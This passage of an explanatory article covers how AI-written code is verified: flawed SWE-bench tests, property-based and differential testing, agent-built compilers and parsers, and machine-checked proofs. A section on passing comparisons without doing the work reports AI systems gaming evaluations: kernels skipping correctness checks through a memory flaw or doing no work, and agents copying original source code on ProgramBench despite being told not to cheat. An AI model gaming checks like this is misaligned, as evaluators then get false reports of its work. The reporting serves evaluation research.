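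The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. In one task, a patch to the web framework Django had to give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that did not convert other kinds of values to text had passed.

Added tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8 percent figure. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent, which is the safer figure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that the larger count still depends on the assumptions in the revised tests. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed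 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

GPT-5's first tests for each issue rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests that merely ran more of the code raised this number to 198, while the tests against deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a line of code without checking what the line does, so high coverage is weak evidence of correctness.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores are inflated when an evaluation skips existing test files that the human fix didn't change. Krentsel and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8 percent of accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified fail the developers' own tests.

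Human reviewers are stricter still. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Those patches weren't necessarily incorrect, because maintainers also care about style and quality. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the reviews.

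### Correct programs that failed

The same benchmarks also reject correct patches. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify, and in 18.8 percent they checked functionality that wasn't part of the task. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any patch that gave this function a different name failed.

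The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that models tend to fail, where flawed tests should be most common. That is still about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent.

When a task's tests are flawed in this way, a pass can be more suspicious than a failure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from Django's history. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The requirement that the code's author has not seen the tests or the answers therefore fails even when the agent can't access them while it works.

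OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classified 200 of them as broken, while human engineers, five per task, classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the task description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

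The best models had reached 80.3 percent on this benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, broken tasks that these models passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these tasks had tests that were too lax. The engineers chose lax tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigating agents did so in 4.1 percent. In other broken tasks, the models may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement.

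Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge the patches.

| Benchmark | Accepted wrong patches | Rejected correct patches |
|---|---|---|
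| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve has an interest in this result and its judge could also be wrong, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the explanation is plausible. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as handwritten programs that check observable behaviour and do not require a particular implementation. Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check a specific change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

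### Properties as feedback for agents

Properties have a similar advantage over unit tests when an agent uses them to improve its code. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) argues that a model which writes faulty code will often write equally faulty expected outputs, because both take the same reasoning. For example, to write a unit test that runs a sorting function on 50 numbers, the model has to sort them itself, but to write the property it only has to know what "sorted" means. In the paper's system, Property-Generated Solver, one agent writes the code, and another checks it against properties and returns feedback that is as simple as possible. As with postconditions, the argument is weaker when the full property is the same formula as the program.

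Some properties can be tested without an expected output. Keefer's example is a pair of functions that turn a user record into text and back. Running one after the other should return the original record. Checking this catches many mistakes, but two functions that return their input unchanged also pass, just as the identity sorter passes a test that only compares contents. Keefer, who works for the testing company Antithesis, admits that such examples are easy cases and that much software is messier.

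There is good evidence that property-based tests find bugs that other testing has missed. Naziri and colleagues tested ten programs, including compilers, databases and deep learning libraries, using two systems in which language models write property-based tests. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of these bugs after the models' training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Specialised fuzzers ran more of the code in the compilers and in the database PostgreSQL than the better of the two systems did, so the methods complement each other.

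Programmers have reported similar results. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recommends fuzzing as the default way to test agents' code. He says heavy testing without code review has produced much better software than any review-based process he has seen. This is one programmer's experience, and his career began with a decade at a company that tested this way.

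If a model writes a wrong property, an agent told to make every test pass may change correct code to satisfy it. For example, a property might require each element of a sorted list to be larger than the one before. A correct sorter fails this test on `[0, 0]`, and the simplest way to make the test pass is to change the sorter so that it removes repeated numbers. Keefer calls properties written by a model "almost pure upside" because at worst somebody loses time on a violation that doesn't matter, which is true when a person investigates the violation.

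## Matching the output of a reference program

To write a property, somebody has to define a correct answer, and for some programs the definition is about as long as the code. If a trusted program already does the job, developers can skip the definition and require the new program to give the same output. For a sorter, with Hypothesis choosing the inputs again, the test is one line long:

```python
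@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_against_reference(xs):
    assert generated_sorter(list(xs)) == sorted(xs)
```

Comparing a sorting program's output with a reference program's can catch the same incorrect programs as checking that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and the test's author doesn't have to remember to check the items.

Reference output comes in three main forms:

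- A stored output, often called a snapshot or golden file, is a result that a developer saved from an earlier run of a trusted program. It covers only the input that produced it.
- A conformance suite is a collection of inputs together with the outputs that a standard requires. Anybody who implements the standard can run it.
- In differential testing, the tester runs several implementations on the same inputs and looks for differences, which is how *CLIR* (2026), a paper on compiler testing, defines the method. The tester can keep adding new inputs, because the reference program is there to run.

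### What a match and a mismatch tell the developer

A reference program can be run on any input, including odd cases that a written specification would probably omit. If a user asks a calendar program for 31 February, the reference might print an error or roll over to March, and the new program must do the same. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) likens running the reference to asking a product manager what should happen when a user adds a certain option.

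A program that must match the reference's output must also reproduce its bugs. The comparison can also reject a correct program when there is more than one right answer. If a function must return a position where 3 occurs in `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, both 0 and 2 are right, but only one of them matches the reference.

A mismatch can be very hard to act on, because the output of a large program depends on many parts and one wrong part can spoil all of it. Suppose a new compiler gets one rule for dividing integers wrong. An operating system compiled with it may fail to start. The blank screen doesn't show which of several thousand files was compiled incorrectly, and there are no intermediate results to check. An agent that fixes three of four faults still gets the same blank screen, so it can't see its progress.

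### Random programs for testing compilers

Compilers are well suited to differential testing because most major languages have several good ones, and because the worst compiler bugs are silent. In a miscompilation, the compiler accepts a valid program and produces machine code that does something the language standard doesn't allow.

Csmith, a tool from Regehr's research group, generates random C programs. A tester compiles each program with two compilers, or with one compiler with and without optimization, then runs both executables and compares their outputs, which are typically checksums. If the outputs differ, at least one of the compilations is wrong.

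This only works if the random programs are valid. For instance, the C standard doesn't define the result of adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers may handle it differently. Csmith therefore avoids such operations, as *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) explains. YARPGen, from the same group, in effect has a built-in interpreter, so it can predict what each program should print without a second compiler.

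Testers who have neither a second compiler nor a predicted output can still test a compiler by giving it several versions of a program that should behave identically on certain inputs. If the compiled versions produce different outputs on those inputs, the compiler has a bug. The Solidity paper points out that this method relies heavily on the versions being equivalent.

The retrospective *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that Csmith found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compiler projects. Its author had spent years on GPUVerify, a tool that proves programs for graphics processors free of data races. Audiences kept asking whether they could trust the graphics compiler, since a proof about the source code gives limited assurance if the compiler then adds a bug. An undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, adapted Csmith to OpenCL, a language for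 such processors, and the new tool found more than 50 compiler bugs. The author calls this a revelation after GPUVerify, because there were no false alarms to deal with.

A random program that triggers a bug may be long, and the differing checksums don't show the cause. Testers therefore use a reducer such as C-Reduce, which keeps deleting pieces of the program as long as the checksums from the two compilers still differ. Usually only a few lines remain, and a programmer or an agent can start debugging from those.

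### Sixteen agents and one kernel

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the best-known attempt to build a large program by checking it mostly against existing tests and reference programs. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust from scratch, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families, as well as SQLite, PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

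Each agent ran in an endless loop and chose its own work. To claim a task, it wrote a small file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He wrote that the checker has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

He also designed the test output for a model to read. The tests printed only a few lines and put each error on the same line as the word ERROR so that a text search would find it. Because agents would spend hours running tests, a fast option ran only 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent's sample stayed fixed, so the agent could detect when it had broken something, and the samples varied between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

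While the test suites contained many separate failures, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source project. The agents then tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini's solution was to use GCC, which already compiles the kernel correctly, for most of the files:

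1. The test script picks a random small part of the kernel's files for the new compiler and compiles the rest with GCC.
2. It combines all the files into a kernel and checks whether the kernel works. If so, the new compiler handled its share correctly.
3. If not, the script recompiles some of the suspect files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down the faulty ones.

If one of 1,000 files is faulty, halving the number of suspect files with each build finds it in about ten builds. The random choice also gave different agents different files, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. The test still checked whether a whole kernel worked, but agents could now trace a failure to a particular file.

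This search missed some bugs that appeared only when the new compiler translated both files in a particular pair. If halving puts the two files in different halves, both halves pass. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 files, too many to build a kernel for each. Carlini found the failing pairs with delta debugging, which starts from a set of files that fails and repeatedly removes files, keeping a removal only if the remaining set still fails.

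The method requires swapping parts between the new program and the reference. The kernel suits it because compilers translate its files separately, and a linker can join files from two compilers. A sorting function usually doesn't suit it, because half of the new version can't run with half of the reference version.

The finished compiler calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, because Linux allows 32 kilobytes for this code and its own version took more than 60. The new compiler's assembler and linker were still somewhat buggy. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke what already worked, even though Carlini had added stricter automatic checks to prevent this.

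### Bugs that the test suites missed

Someone then ran randomly generated programs through the compiler and posted the results on GitHub. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) considered this a poor result and ran his own audit. He had YARPGen generate programs until the compiler miscompiled one, reduced that program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a test for it.

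One of the reduced programs divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1119164001. The failure would be explained by a bug that Codex fixed, in which an optimization treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they fitted in a signed 32-bit variable, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Regehr describes most of the bugs as mistakes that somebody would make if they implemented C without reading the standard closely. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds faults in the optimizer.

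| Test of Claude's C compiler | Result |
|---|---|
| Most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite | 99% passed |
| 101 Csmith programs | 14 miscompiled |
| 101 YARPGen programs | 5 miscompiled |
| About 200,000 YARPGen programs, after 11 fixes | none miscompiled |
| About 200,000 Csmith programs, after the same fixes | none miscompiled |

The last row is the most informative because Regehr had taken his failing programs from YARPGen, so the Csmith programs were a fresh test. The compiler had also done worse on Csmith programs before, so the fixes seem to have corrected general faults. By the 3/n rule, the repaired compiler fails on fewer than about 0.0015 percent of the programs that Csmith generates, though both tools cover only part of C. The compiler proved repairable, although Regehr had thought it might be too specialized to its original tests for anyone to fix.

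In his later essay on executable oracles, Regehr put the number of miscompilation bugs "within easy reach" at 34, without explaining how this relates to the 11 fixes. On either count, the compiler had passed its test suites with at least several of these bugs remaining. He argues that it wouldn't have had them if Csmith and YARPGen had been part of the testing loop from the start, and the speed of the repairs supports him. The agents already had GCC to compare with, but Carlini describes using it only on the kernel's own files, which are a fixed set of inputs, and the agents had no generator of new ones.

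Codex could also check its fixes against reference compilers, and it needed no other guidance. It went badly wrong once, when the reduction had left a program with undefined behaviour. GCC's output for such a program isn't a correct answer, so an agent told to match it is trying to reproduce an arbitrary result. Regehr noticed and threw the work away.

Matching a reference program's output also doesn't guarantee that the compiled code is fast. Even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all optimizations off. Regehr suggests counting the instructions that a compiled program executes and giving the model the count for GCC's unoptimized code as a baseline. He speculates that Claude would then have done much better.

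A later project did include Csmith. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a C compiler that an autonomous system of agents wrote from an empty codebase. The developers used it to compile 100 Csmith programs and compared the checksums with those from Clang, LLVM's C compiler. The new compiler miscompiled six programs and failed to compile another 29 because of errors in assigning processor registers. Later revisions fixed all six miscompilations and 26 of the 29 failures. However, the developers used the same 100 programs each time, so the improvement is weak evidence of how often the compiler would fail on new ones.

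### Small inputs and intermediate results

Comparing whole outputs can still help locate a fault if each input is small. The html5lib-tests conformance suite takes this approach for HTML parsers, which turn the text of a web page into a tree of elements. One input is `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes `<b>` while the `<p>` inside it is still open and closes an `<i>` that was never opened. The HTML standard nevertheless prescribes an exact tree, with an empty bold element followed by a paragraph containing another empty bold element. If a parser gets this wrong, the fault is probably in its handling of misnested tags.

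Emil Stenström used the suite to build JustHTML, a parser written in Python, as he describes in Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*. The agents' first attempt passed fewer than 1 percent of the tests. They raised this to 30 percent and then to 100, but the parser was slow, even after an agent rewrote part of it in Rust. While looking for alternatives, Stenström found html5ever, a fast parser written entirely in Rust. He discarded his code and had the agents start again from html5ever's structure, and the pass rate again rose from under 1 percent to 100. The project took a couple of months of spare time. The final parser is about 3,000 lines long and passes more than 8,500 tests.

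Stenström says he still doesn't properly know HTML5. He reviewed the code and steered its design, but the agents used the test suite to tell whether they were making progress. He later wrote in Friendly Bit's *JustHTML* that much of the code came from trial and error against the tests.

When he ran the same tests on other parsers, none passed 90 percent. Even html5lib, the reference implementation, passed 88 percent. Agents asked to match html5lib's output on the suite's inputs would therefore have had to reproduce its errors on about one test in eight. A conformance suite can correct a reference program's errors, but only on the inputs it contains.

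Stenström then treated the suite as a complete specification. He measured which lines of code the tests never ran and told the agent to delete them, which cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453 and made it faster. Worried that he had removed too much, he had the agent write a fuzzer, which found pages that crashed the parser. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million generated pages without a crash. That doesn't show that it built the right trees for them. Comparing its output with html5ever's on the same pages could have tested this.

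The suite also makes it easy to port the parser to other languages. According to ikyle.me's *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*, Simon Willison had GPT-5.2 port it to JavaScript in four and a half hours. The article also describes a Swift port made with Claude, which passed the whole suite too, but fuzzing again turned up crashes.

Developers can also compare results partway through the program. Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, did this when he moved part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust (*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, 2026). That part parses a JavaScript program into a syntax tree, then turns the tree into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes. Kling required the Rust version to produce the same bytecode as the C++ version, byte for byte, and also checked that the syntax trees were identical. Like Turing's column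 totals, the trees help locate a fault. It must be in the parsing if the trees differ, and in the later stage if only the bytecode does.

Identical bytecode is also stronger evidence than identical results from a test program. The same engine runs the bytecode in both cases, so the JavaScript program will behave the same on every input, including those that nobody tested.

Kling directed Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts and had different models review the result for mistakes. The port produced 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and he estimates that it would have taken several months by hand. He found no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the JavaScript conformance suite, or in 12,461 of the browser's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script they processed. By the end of February,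 Ladybird (2026) had enabled the Rust version by default on all platforms.

The port inherits any faults in the original. Kling made compatibility with the C++ version the top priority and correctness "a close second". The Rust code imitates how the C++ code assigns registers, since any other choice would change the output bytes. He admits that the code isn't idiomatic Rust and plans to simplify it once the project can retire the C++ version, which will then no longer be available for comparison.

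### Passing the comparison without doing the work

Comparing outputs is less reliable when the program under test can access the reference program's answer. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, which are small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics processors. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. An outside user then examined some of the kernels, and part of the speedup turned out to be false (Import AI, 2025).

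*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes Sakana AI's explanation that its system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation handled memory, which sometimes let it skip the correctness check. The company apologised, made its evaluation more robust and began revising its results.

Other tests of generated kernels have the same weakness. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks for passing the lab's benchmark, KernelBench. Some kernels do nothing and pass because of how the evaluation reuses memory. In other cases, the model writes a kernel but never calls it, and uses an existing library for the calculation. The output is then correct, but the model has skipped the task of writing a faster kernel.

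In January 2026, the company Wafer reported a kernel that appeared to be 104 times faster than PyTorch. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) explains that the kernel was reading garbage from memory and had passed every check until Wafer added one for determinism, which requires the same input to always give the same result.

Kernels are optimized for speed, and the fastest kernel is one that computes nothing. A system that tries many versions and keeps the fastest one that passes therefore favors versions that exploit flaws in the comparison with the reference program.

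Evaluators can close many of these loopholes by scoring the program where it can't access the reference. Epoch AI and METR do this in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a whole program. Epoch AI runs the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, then checks the recorded output elsewhere. An agent could also store the expected answers in a table, so the benchmark hides an average of 34 percent of the tests from it. When the researchers told an agent to cheat, it never succeeded.

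Internet access makes cheating much easier. Yang and colleagues gave four models open internet access on ProgramBench, their benchmark for rebuilding programs, and told them not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a majority of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. These rates are rough, since the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of these models' tasks. The main experiment blocks internet access, but Snorkel AI (2026) mentions a later report from the ProgramBench team that agents gamed the benchmark anyway.

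### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

ProgramBench, released in May 2026, has 200 tasks, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. In each task, the agent gets the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It must write a program that behaves the same, using any language and design.

Another agent made the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording the output. It kept adding inputs to reach more of the code. In a sample of 100 tasks, the tests ran 79.7 percent of the original's lines on average. The researchers removed every test that a dummy program could pass. The tests don't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program that passes may be far slower than the original.

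None of the nine models in the first evaluation passed all the tests on any task. These are four of them:

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average model calls per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Lieret (2026) announced the first solved task within a week, on 12 May. GPT-5.5 had solved it at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

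A model can get most of a program right and still score zero, because a single failed test is enough to fail a task. The median task has 770 tests. If a program had a 99 percent chance of passing each test, and failures were independent, it would pass all of them about once in 2,300 attempts. With a 99.9 percent chance, it would pass them all 46 percent of the time. Real failures are not independent, since one missing feature breaks many tests at once.

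The agents also made limited use of the reference. They could run it as often as they liked within six hours and 1,000 steps, but they stopped on their own in 98.1 percent of the runs. GPT 5.4 typically ran 17 commands and wrote 96 percent of its final code in one go. The agents could have found more mismatches by trying more inputs, but they had to think of the inputs themselves, and they weren't told that their programs were still failing.

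MirrorCode, by contrast, gives the agent a tool that scores its program on the visible tests whenever it asks, and the budgets are much larger. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56 percent, though every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

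Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251, while a human engineer without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case in a command for editing dates. The task is therefore strictly unsolved, although Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect.

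The visible tests may not explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks, because the programs and the spending also differ. Running Opus 4.7 on gotree cost about 66 times as much as running it on an average ProgramBench task.

A program can match the original's behaviour however its code is organized. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 60 percent had at most three code files. Some of the difference in length may come from features that the solutions lack. But the models also wrote far fewer functions than the human programmers, and longer ones, which makes it harder to test parts of the program separately when its output is wrong.

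Models have probably seen many of the original programs in training, since both benchmarks use open-source software. Yang and colleagues tested whether this affected scores by requiring a different language from the original's. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, while those of all three GPT models rose. In MirrorCode, models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had partly memorized. Epoch AI concludes that memorization isn't the main explanation for the results but can't rule out that it raises the scores.

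## Machine-checked proofs of generated code

Most comparisons with a reference program, like most tests, check only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof can show that a postcondition holds for every input, because its variables stand for any list or any number. Hoare wrote such a proof by hand for his division program. Today a tool called a verifier works out what has to be proved, and a program checks the proof.

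### From a postcondition to a few formulas

This is a sorter in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier that checked the circuit designs described earlier:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures Ascending(ys)
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
{
  ys := [];
  var rest := xs;
  while |rest| > 0
    invariant Ascending(ys) && multiset(ys) + multiset(rest) == multiset(xs)
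    decreases |rest|
  {
    assert rest == [rest[0]] + rest[1..];
    ys := Insert(rest[0], ys);
    rest := rest[1..];
  }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the two parts of the postcondition. A multiset records how often each number occurs, like Python's `Counter`. The program takes numbers from the front of `rest` and inserts each in its place in `ys`. The method `Insert` has its own contract: given a number and an ascending list, it returns an ascending list with the same contents plus that number.

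The loop invariant is that `ys` is ascending and that `ys` and `rest` together contain exactly the numbers in `xs`. As in Hoare's invariant x = r + y·q, each pass moves something from one part to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

The verifier computes a list of formulas called verification conditions from the code, the contracts and the invariant. If these conditions are all true, the program meets its postcondition on every input.

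| Point in the program | Verification condition |
|---|---|
| Before the first pass | The empty list is ascending, and its contents plus those of `xs` equal those of `xs` |
| At the call to `Insert` | `ys` is ascending, as `Insert` requires |
| After each pass | If the invariant held before the pass and `rest` was not empty, the invariant still holds |
| After each pass | `rest` is shorter than before |
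| After the loop | If the invariant holds and `rest` is empty, `ys` is ascending and has the contents of `xs` |

The verifier finds these formulas by working backwards. After a pass, `ys` and `rest` must together contain exactly the numbers in `xs`, repeats included. The last line of the loop replaces `rest` with `rest[1..]`, which is `rest` without its first element, so just before that line the same must hold for `ys` and `rest[1..]`. By its contract, `Insert` has just added `rest[0]` to `ys`. So before the call, the old `ys`, `rest[0]` and `rest[1..]` must together contain exactly the numbers in `xs`, and they do, because `rest` consists of `rest[0]` followed by `rest[1..]`.

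A handful of conditions covers infinitely many lists because none of them is specific to a particular list. The condition that `rest` gets shorter also proves that the loop ends, which Hoare's original rules could not prove.

Suppose a model writes an `Insert` that leaves the list unchanged when the number is already there, which would turn the program into the deduplicating sorter. Dafny would fail to prove the second part of `Insert`'s postcondition, which is false when 3 is inserted into `[3]`. It would still accept the code in `Sort`, because that code relies only on `Insert`'s contract. The failed proof therefore shows that the fault is in `Insert`, even though it makes the whole sorter incorrect.

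### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny passes each condition to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make the condition false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the condition is proved. If it finds some, it may have found a bug, and it can also run out of time. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

The author must still supply the invariant. If the one above left out the clause about contents, it would still be true but too weak to imply the postcondition, and Dafny would reject a correct program. The `assert` line is obvious to a reader, but without this hint the solver might never split `rest` the way the proof needs. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that writing such annotations requires knowledge of logic that most developers lack, and presents a tool that uses language models to add them. A bad suggestion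 does no harm, because the verifier has to prove an invariant before relying on it.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), the author states a theorem and constructs the proof, usually with commands called tactics that each handle a common kind of step. In Lean, the theorem for a sorter could read:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Int) :
    Ascending (sort xs) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
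```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. If `sort` is a recursive function, the proof uses induction instead of a loop invariant. The theorem is true of the empty list, and if it is true of a list, it is also true of that list with one more number at the front.

This can prove things that a solver can't, but it takes more work than Dafny's method. In CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's developers. Dafny users must also trust two large programs, the solver and the one that generates the conditions. Lean and Rocq turn every finished proof into a complete list of elementary steps, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

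### Why the author need not be trusted

Since the proof checker's kernel examines every step, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model hallucinates and the agent has to try again. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Claude Code wrote most of the proofs for xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and the team was glad not to have to read them.

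A sound checker rejects every faulty program, however many an agent writes, whereas an agent that keeps writing faulty programs will eventually produce one that passes a set of random tests. The agent can also read every error message and adapt to it without weakening the result, because there is no sample of inputs to fit. It can pass only by proving the theorem, unless the checker has a bug or a feature that lets the agent skip the proof.

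Proof languages let an author skip a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof, with a warning, and Dafny accepts `assume false`, from which every other condition follows. Both are easy to search for. People still have to read the theorem, because a proof can be valid even when the specification is weak.

### How often models succeed

*Vericoding* means generating code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) reported the largest test of it so far. The test gave nine models formal specifications and, for most tasks, five attempts, and returned the checker's error messages after each failure.

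| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model | The same for HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% | 93.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.2% | 26.1% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% | 8.1% |

The paper's headline figures, in the fourth column, pool the attempts of all nine models (up to 45 for most tasks). Pooling is reasonable here because the checker identifies the valid answer, but no single model came close to these rates.

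The gap between the languages also appears on versions of the same HumanEval problems, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain it. Bursuc and colleagues suggest several causes. Dafny's integers can be any size, while Verus uses Rust's fixed-size integers, so a proof must show that no addition overflows. Models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. A person writing Lean also sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models saw it at most five times per task. The experiment imposed that limit, so the Lean figure probably understates what an agent with normal access to the tool could have done at the time.

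The models wrote plausible implementations easily and failed mostly on the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often, although most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. Adding an English description to the formal specification made no significant difference. Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9 percent of the specifications behind successful answers to be too weak, so those successes are weaker evidence that the code is correct.

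DafnyBench, an older benchmark, supplies finished programs, and the model only has to add the invariants and hints. The best result in June 2024 was 68 percent, with Claude 3 Opus. Just over a year later, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89 percent, and 96 percent of the programs were solved by at least one of the models tested.

Since then, the programs have become far larger, and the figures above are weak evidence about current models. In February 2026, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. In *Lean*, the language's designer, De Moura (2026), reports the reaction that this "was not expected to be possible yet". *lf-lean*, from the verification company Theorem, covers the translation of 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean, each checked against an automatically generated specification. The company estimates that the verification alone would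 have taken people about two and a half years.

In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol. One of them is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof for the unmodified library's machine code.

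People still did a good deal of the thinking in some of this work. For xv6, the researchers laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. These projects report what agents finished, so they show that agents can now prove things about real software, but not how often agents succeed.

### Tests turned into theorems

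The broadest attempt so far is by Anthropic and Theorem. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Claude proves security properties of 123 open-source libraries that people already use. The libraries' developers had not written them with proofs in mind, and almost none had a formal specification.

The researchers got their specifications from existing tests. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each has at least one fuzz harness, a small function that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. A fuzzer calls the harness millions of times with different bytes and waits for a crash. The theorem replaces the millions of calls with "for all":

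1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set.
2. The specification requires that, for every input under 64 MB, this program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
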